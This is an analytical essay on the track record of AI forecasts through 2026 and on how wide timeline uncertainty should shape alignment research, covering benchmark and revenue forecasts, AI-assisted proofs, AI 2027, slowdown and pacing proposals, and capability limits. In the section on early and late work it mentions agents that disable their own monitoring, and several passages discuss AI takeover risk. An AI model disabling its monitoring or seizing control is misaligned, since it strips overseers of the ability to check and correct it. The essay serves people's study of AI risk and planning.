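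Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The typical individual in either group did not beat a simple rule that extends the current trend, and even the median of everyone's forecasts did not beat it.

### Scores and revenue in 2025 and 2026

People who followed AI closely were much better at forecasting 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey around the start of that year. Most were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

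| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
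| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Respondents were close on the first three and too low on two others. They were much further off on revenue, which many expected to double or triple in a year but which grew almost fivefold. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI by a factor of about three. In this survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the tests no better than those who expected it later, so short-term accuracy was not linked to shorter timelines.

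The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel did worse. Todd, who joined it in August 2025, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists' forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

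One forecast was out of date almost as soon as it was made. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest 80% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. According to Todd, AI had already reached three hours in April. METR published its measurement of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, while the panel was still answering.

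Todd attributes some of his own errors to the shape of the curve that AI test scores follow. Scores often rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If the odds of solving a problem double every few months, a score of 2% rises to about 4% and then 8%, but three more doublings take it to 40%. Somebody who sees the rise from 2% to 4% and expects the score to keep gaining two points at a time will soon be badly wrong.

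His second error was to hedge. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one. That was sensible, and he would have looked wise if progress had slowed.

### A median of 2054 for something AI did in 2026

The largest error on record comes from a December 2024 survey, in which AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI Impacts had still not published the results in October 2025, so most people first saw this figure in 2026, when it was already nearly obsolete.

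In July 2025, AI models solved five of the six problems at the Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Fortune (2026) describes the results that followed. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős's. In July, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used Claude to settle the Jacobian conjecture, and other mathematicians had checked the result by the next morning. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem. On 20 November, sixteen months after the Olympiad, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

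The researchers' median implied a wait of about 29 years, and the actual wait was under two. But a median doesn't rule out early dates. If the chance of success had been the same every year, a median wait of 29 years would have left about a 5% chance of success in the first two. Other forecasters also gave early success a low but not negligible chance. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027 and now calls this "woefully off".

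Events given a 5% or 10% chance should happen now and then, so a single one is not a serious failure for the forecaster. The miss matters more because the Olympiad, MATH and FrontierMath forecasts had all gone wrong in the same way, and people had seen some of those results before making the later forecasts.

Whether a forecast has come true can also depend on its wording. The panel's question has clearly been resolved, because it counted substantial help from AI. Metaculus's *When will AI solve a millennium problem* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge worked with Claude, so the Riemann proof may not qualify, and the question could stay open for years. Only 17 people had answered it by June 2026, with a median of December 2035. If the proof doesn't qualify, the gap between 2026 and 2035 would reflect Metaculus's conditions more than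 AI's ability.

Todd says he wrongly expected a big gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, so he thought good scores on FrontierMath would come well before original results. The gap turned out to be months. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted this, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

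*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cautions that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field. That bias would make forecasts too early, but AI Impacts' respondents predicted dates that were too late. If they were unusually optimistic, the rest of the profession must have expected even later dates.

### Radiologists and driverless cars

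Forecasts of when AI would take over whole jobs have mostly been too early. In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people "should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

Both deadlines have passed. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed over 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Deena Mousa wrote in *Works in Progress* in September 2025 that American hospitals had offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year, although regulators had approved hundreds of AI tools for reading scans. She gave several reasons. Most tools look for one kind of problem in one kind of image, and many do worse in hospitals that didn't supply their training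 data. Radiologists also spend much of their time on other work, such as talking to patients and other doctors.

Hinton told the Times that he had been speaking only about reading images and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His defense is partly fair, since AI did become very good at reading some kinds of image. But his advice to stop training radiologists relied on a forecast about the whole job, and a hospital that followed it would now be short of staff.

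In the 2010s, some carmakers predicted that driverless cars would arrive much sooner than they did. In August 2016, Ford said it would mass-produce a car with no steering wheel for taxi services by 2021. It still hadn't done so when it closed its driverless-car venture, Argo AI, in 2022. In April 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

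These forecasters were right that driverless cars were possible. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later added other cities. But the forecasters underestimated how long it takes to go from a good demonstration to a service that works almost every time. A car that makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles will complete about 97% of 30-mile demonstrations without one. Over the roughly 13,000 miles a typical American driver covers in a year, the same car would make about 13 dangerous mistakes.

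The same problem could delay AI in any job where mistakes are serious and hard to undo. Mathematics is at the opposite extreme, because an AI can fail a thousand times in private and needs only one correct proof.

### What company leaders predicted

The heads of AI companies have a reason to exaggerate, and their predicted dates have tended to be too early. In March 2024, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. On any broad reading of that claim, he was wrong, since AI systems managing a café and a shop were still losing money in 2026. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later this wasn't true of the software industry, though Amodei said in October that it was true inside Anthropic.

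Over the last 18 months, such forecasts have needed only a modest correction. Todd finds that company leaders were almost the only group to expect too much, and that reading their "in six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. That rule would have put Amodei's 90% between September 2025 and September 2026.

Applying the rule to longer forecasts would be risky. Tripling the time adds one year to a six-month forecast but ten years to a five-year forecast. Ford and Tesla made their promises one to five years ahead, and they weren't simply late by a factor of three.

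It is too early to judge the most alarming predictions from company leaders. In May 2025, Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, a period that ends in 2030.

### Jobs and economic growth

Large effects on employment have taken longer to arrive than many people expected. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were in occupations at high risk of automation, "perhaps" within a decade or two. They were estimating what machines might be able to do, but many people read the figure as a forecast of lost jobs. More Americans had jobs in 2023 than in 2013.

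AI has also had no large effect on total employment or GDP so far, according to Todd. He and most other forecasters had predicted in March 2025 that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while. The lack of a large effect counts against anyone who expected mass unemployment by 2026, but it does little to settle the argument between short and long timelines, because people on both sides predicted it. Erdil expected normal growth in 2026 because he thought AI would remain limited for decades, while Todd expected it because companies take time to adopt even very good AI.

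Revenue is the one economic measure on which AI has clearly exceeded forecasts. But $100 billion a year in revenue is only about 0.1% of world output. Revenue could double several more times before it showed up clearly in growth figures, so a forecaster could greatly underestimate revenue and still be right about GDP.

### Scoring AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario is easier to score than most forecasts because it describes events almost month by month. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues compared it with what had happened and judged that reality was moving about 70–90% as fast as the scenario. In the scenario, the leading AI company is earning revenue at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts the real figure, for Anthropic, at around $65 billion, so the scenario's revenue forecast was too low.

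The score measures how far events lag behind the scenario. The scenario came out in April 2025, so something it places in December 2027 was then 32 months away. At 90% of the scenario's pace, it would take 36 months and come in April 2028, and at 70% it would take 46 months and come in February 2029.

There are two reasons for caution. Some of the scenario's authors did the grading, although they publish their reasoning. More importantly, only the early part of the scenario can be tested so far. In the scenario, most of the change comes in 2027, when AI takes over AI research and progress becomes many times faster. Progress at 80% of the predicted pace in 2026 is good evidence that the authors understood how existing trends would continue, but weak evidence about whether that acceleration will happen.

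### Cotra's grades for her own forecasts

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions for the year in five areas. In each area, she chose one task that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing and a harder one that she gave a 20% chance. She graded the predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), in mid-August.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Grade | Harder task (20%) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
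| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player's results after 50 hours of *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | On track | Make a longer film fit for a festival | Possible this year |
| Designing games | Make a basic two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a very good ten-hour one | Not done |
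| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

She gave five of the predictions an 80% chance of coming true by the end of the year and the other five a 20% chance, so if her probabilities were right, about five of the ten should come true. By August, four had come true or probably had, and a couple more were on the way, so the total may end up close to what she expected. But they came early, and she estimates that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

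The individual results are more informative than the average. In early 2025, Claude was stuck for days in one cave in *Pokémon Red*, but in June 2026 it finished *Pokémon FireRed* in around 50 hours. AI found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open mathematical questions in a couple of months, but several people told her that it couldn't explain the results well enough to write the papers. Nobody had found an AI that had planned a wedding from start to finish, although plenty of couples would pay for that service. She blames poor reliability and judgement, which do more damage in a long project with real suppliers.

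Cotra's software forecast was further off. She expected METR's 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours in February. By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours. In November, results on METR's newer tasks suggested a horizon of about a working week, near the top of her original range.

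### From test scores to thirty-year forecasts

The Riemann proof came decades before the researchers' median, so their other medians may also be decades too late. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2050 and to do every task better than people by 2047. They evidently thought such a problem would be one of the last things AI could solve. If they were right about the order, AI should soon be able to do the other tasks too.

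It is more likely that the forecasters had the order of the tasks wrong. Unlike the wedding and the café, mathematics needs no robots, customers or permits, and a computer can check the answers, which makes it an ideal subject for reinforcement learning. Nor can one correction fit every forecast. The open problem took about a fifteenth of the expected time, but shortening the 2023 survey's 24-year wait for HLMI by the same factor would put HLMI in 2025, and it didn't arrive then.

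A milder correction is harder to reject. Halving the wait until 2047 would give 2035, and applying Cotra's 30–50% would give a date between the earlier one suggested by the two surveys and the original 2047. But Cotra doesn't think she should mechanically raise her chances of extreme outcomes just because easier milestones came early. A correction based on one kind of task is a guess when applied to another. Even so, AI could move quickly from the easier milestones to the harder ones if it takes over research.

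Forecasts with known outcomes are also an unusual group, because somebody has to define the question exactly, collect the data and get an answer within a few years. Questions about judgement, trust or running an organisation rarely have a score that anyone can look up. Tasks that are easy to define and mark are also the easiest for developers to train AI to do, so scored questions probably make AI progress look faster than it is across all work. Planned Obsolescence makes this point about Cotra's own ten tasks.

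Which forecasters look accurate also depends on the period reviewed. AI progress sped up between 2021 and 2025, so in a review of forecasts made in those years, almost anybody who expected the old pace would have predicted too little progress. A similar review of AI forecasts in 1975, or of driverless car forecasts in 2021, would have given readers reason to distrust optimists.

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters held different views of the future, so readers can't simply adopt the long-term views of those who did best on recent questions.

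Long-term forecasts can also be inconsistent in ways that short-term scores would not reveal. The tournament's superforecasters gave even odds that by 2060 there would be "advanced AI", defined as a system that could pass a two-hour conversation test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and learn a classic video game. Hadshar reports that in a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, and a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before that year. These answers are compatible if a system can pass all four tests and still be a poor substitute for workers. Someone who held that view could be wrong by decades about when a system will pass the tests without having to change their growth forecast.

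The next direct check comes in 2030, when the tournament's second group of questions closes. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%.

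## What a wide spread of dates means for alignment work

Alignment researchers have to choose their projects years before anyone will know which forecasts are right. A project is only fully useful if it finishes before the dangerous event, so its planners most need to know the probability that the event will happen before the project is finished. That probability can be substantial even when the median forecast date is decades away.

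### From a forecast to a deadline

If a research programme takes L years, and F(t) is the probability that the event happens within t years, then:

chance of finishing too late = F(L)

The overall forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2039 at about 20%. A thirteen-year alignment programme that starts at the end of 2026 would therefore have about a one in five chance of finishing after AGI arrives, even though the panel's median date is in the late 2050s.

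Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but according to Patel he gives about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. On his forecast, a two-year programme is as likely to be late as the thirteen-year programme is on the panel's forecast.

Two more forecasts from early 2026 give probabilities for more than one date or period. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. Forethought divides Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term, with a 28% chance in the current term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after. The table applies all of these forecasts to programmes that start at the end of 2026.

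| Forecast | Length of programme | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | 13 years | 20% |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | 24 years | 40% |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | 3 years | 25% |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | 7 years | 50% |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 2 years | 28% |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 6 years | 63% |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 10 years | 76% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | 2 years | 20% |
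| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | 2 years | over 50% |

The forecasts are for somewhat different events, and the deadline for alignment work could come before any of them. If people lost the ability to change course two years before AGI, the thirteen-year programme would finish in time only if AGI arrived in 2041 or later. Based on the panel's forecast, its chance of finishing too late would rise to about 24%.

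Nobody knows the lead time L either. If a programme is equally likely to need two years or ten, its chance of finishing too late under Kokotajlo's early forecast is the average of 28% and 76%, or 52%. L may also shrink as AI improves, because AI can do some of the research. Paul Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and Patel reports that Christiano hopes AI systems will solve the problem during the intelligence explosion. That would make L much shorter, but people would have to trust alignment research done by systems they had not yet aligned.

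### Planning for the whole range

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that people should plan for the whole range of credible dates instead of deciding whether timelines are short or long. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He thinks a narrower range would be hard to justify because well-informed people disagree so much and most of them have wide ranges themselves.

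Ord warns officials not to pick whichever credible date suits them. If experts give a local volcano a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor can't ignore the risk just because an eruption is unlikely. Ord also warns against waiting until the date is clear, because by then only rushed, blunt responses may be left.

He also thinks people who already work on AI risk may be giving up too easily on slow projects. He once decided not to write another book because transformative AI seemed too close. A book takes about five years to have an effect, including writing and publishing, and he gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time. The book would therefore keep about 80% of the value it would have without a deadline.

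The same arithmetic shows how much more valuable a longer project must be to justify choosing it over a shorter one. On Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast, a two-year project has a 72% chance of finishing in time and a ten-year project has a 24% chance, so the ten-year project must be three times as valuable. On the panel's forecast, a thirteen-year project needs to be only 1.25 times as valuable as one that has its effect immediately. Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time.

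Many of these slow projects grow. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. New research fields, PhDs and careers in government also take years to produce results.

The 80% figure depends heavily on Ord's forecast, which he made before METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. By their estimate, a five-year book loses at least that share of its value in just over a year.

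Work aimed at later dates also has to suit different conditions. Ord suggests that by 2035 other companies may lead, China may make better chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. He therefore recommends less work that depends on the details of today's AI industry, and more openness to policies that would have no chance now.

### Early work and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked whether an hour of work against a distant danger is worth more now or later. The main reason to wait is what he called nearsightedness. People see distant risks poorly, so early researchers may work on the wrong risk or the wrong part of it, or do something that others would have done later anyway with better tools.

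He gave four reasons to start early:

- **Course setting:** a change of direction saves more effort the sooner it comes.
- **Self-improvement:** people and organisations have longer to use new skills.
- **Growth:** early workers can recruit others. Ord thought one hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth:** some research has to happen in order, as a builder has to finish one storey before starting the next.

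He was least sure about the last. Examples from business suggested that work of this kind needs a head start of only a couple of years, though deep research might need longer.

Ord concluded that people should first build the field and choose its direction, and leave most of the detailed research until later. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He made exceptions for early research that showed whether the risk was real or made the subject respectable to academics.

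Ord based this advice on a survey whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, which gave him 25 to 35 years. He suggested spending about the first decade mainly on building and steering the field. That decade ended in 2024, so even on his original schedule the emphasis should now be moving to technical work. On the November forecasts, it should have moved years ago. If AI arrives in 2028, someone who followed his schedule will have spent ten of the fourteen available years mainly on building and steering the field.

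Nearsightedness is also a weaker objection now that researchers can study agents that disable their own monitoring. It still applies to future systems, because a method that works on today's agents may fail on a superhuman AI researcher.

### The case for betting on short timelines

People can favour betting on short timelines without believing that they are likely. They can argue that their work matters most if transformative AI comes soon, because few people will have prepared and the risk of an AI takeover will be higher. If it comes in 2045, governments and thousands of other researchers will have had time to work on the problem.

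Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines this argument in three scenarios, where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It defines leverage as the good a person can do if a scenario happens. To choose between scenarios, the person multiplies each scenario's leverage by its probability.

Longer timelines have advantages that the simple argument leaves out. The effective altruism community, which funds much of the work on AI risk, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that pace would multiply its resources by two to six. A later intelligence explosion would probably also be slower, leaving more time to use AI systems for safety research.

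Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is better. The note estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. If the scenarios are equally likely, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore focus on the 2027 one only if they could cut the risk there by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points. If they think 2035 is twice as likely, the threshold rises to 2.6 to 3 points.

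These estimates are fragile. The two authors' values for the same scenario differ by a factor of three to five, although both rank 2035 first. They admit that they could have ranked 2027 first if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day.

Their advice on which dates to plan for depends on what a person can offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, should tentatively plan for about 2045.

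If transformative AI turns out to be far away, a field that bet on short timelines will have neglected long-term work, such as teaching students, supporting politicians at the start of their careers and building a community of safety researchers in China. Some of its effort would still be useful, since researchers who come together for an emergency can move on to other problems. Ord also worries about credibility, because many people have heard of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction and may dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passes uneventfully.

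Ord distinguishes hedging from betting. Hedging means giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify. He thinks governments and universities hedge too little against early AI, while people already working on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging. Mowshowitz thinks a good plan has to work if the crucial events come in 2027 and have a fallback if they don't. One person can rarely do both, but a research field can if some members work on emergency measures while others train students.

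### Slowing AI down

Researchers can also reduce the chance of being late by delaying the event, though most short forecasts assume that nobody will delay it. If a slowdown delays every date by D years and alignment research continues, the chance of finishing too late falls from F(L) to F(L − D). A four-year delay would cut the risk for a six-year programme from 63% to 28% on Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast. On the panel's forecast, it would cut the risk for a thirteen-year programme from 20% to about 14%, assuming the chance of the event builds up evenly until 2039. People with short timelines therefore have more to gain from a slowdown, which helps explain why calls for one multiplied after METR's report.

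Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He thinks a company that saw its models going wrong could not risk slowing down if China could steal its work and carry on. He puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

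Erdil and Kokotajlo don't consider their forecasts very far apart, but Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Whether to pause now evidently depends on more than the dates.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants AI development to slow down but not stop. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. He also proposed a speed limit on AI that improves AI, which would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop its successors.

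Anthropic will start with a 14-day wait, as an experiment. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time these measures would gain, assuming the waiting periods last throughout the period of rapid progress.

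| Waiting period | Delay to superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges. The second row is based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. The six-week training delay gains only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates this effect.

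None of these measures would give a programme that needs several more years enough time to finish. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause now to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. Amodei seems more optimistic about what the United States can achieve by itself.

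Häggström (2026) criticizes the 14 days more harshly in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks it would have been fairer to say that the car slows only to 85.

### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that companies agree to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, instead of limiting AI's speed. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one.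 Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Any such limit needs a measure of ability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is on average as uncertain about the next word, or part of a word, as if it had eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so companies would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own scores to start the process, although the scores help competitors see where OpenAI stands.

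Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls perplexity an excellent research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Companies measure it after the first stage of training, so the score doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as a helpful and honest assistant.

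Kaplan still published Anthropic's scores and offered to work with other companies on shared measures.

A common objection to OpenAI's proposal is that models would keep improving under such a limit, mainly because of better methods applied after pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers a partial test by comparing open-weight models that have the same perplexity but were released at different times. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about half as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held at the leading companies, two years of progress would take about four years under a strict limit, or between 2.7 and 5.7 years across the interval.

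That would gain far more time than a 90-day wait if companies set the limit at today's level. But Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies, especially if a limit meant they could improve their models only through later training and longer computation when answering. If they moved most of their computing power into those methods, the delay could be much shorter.
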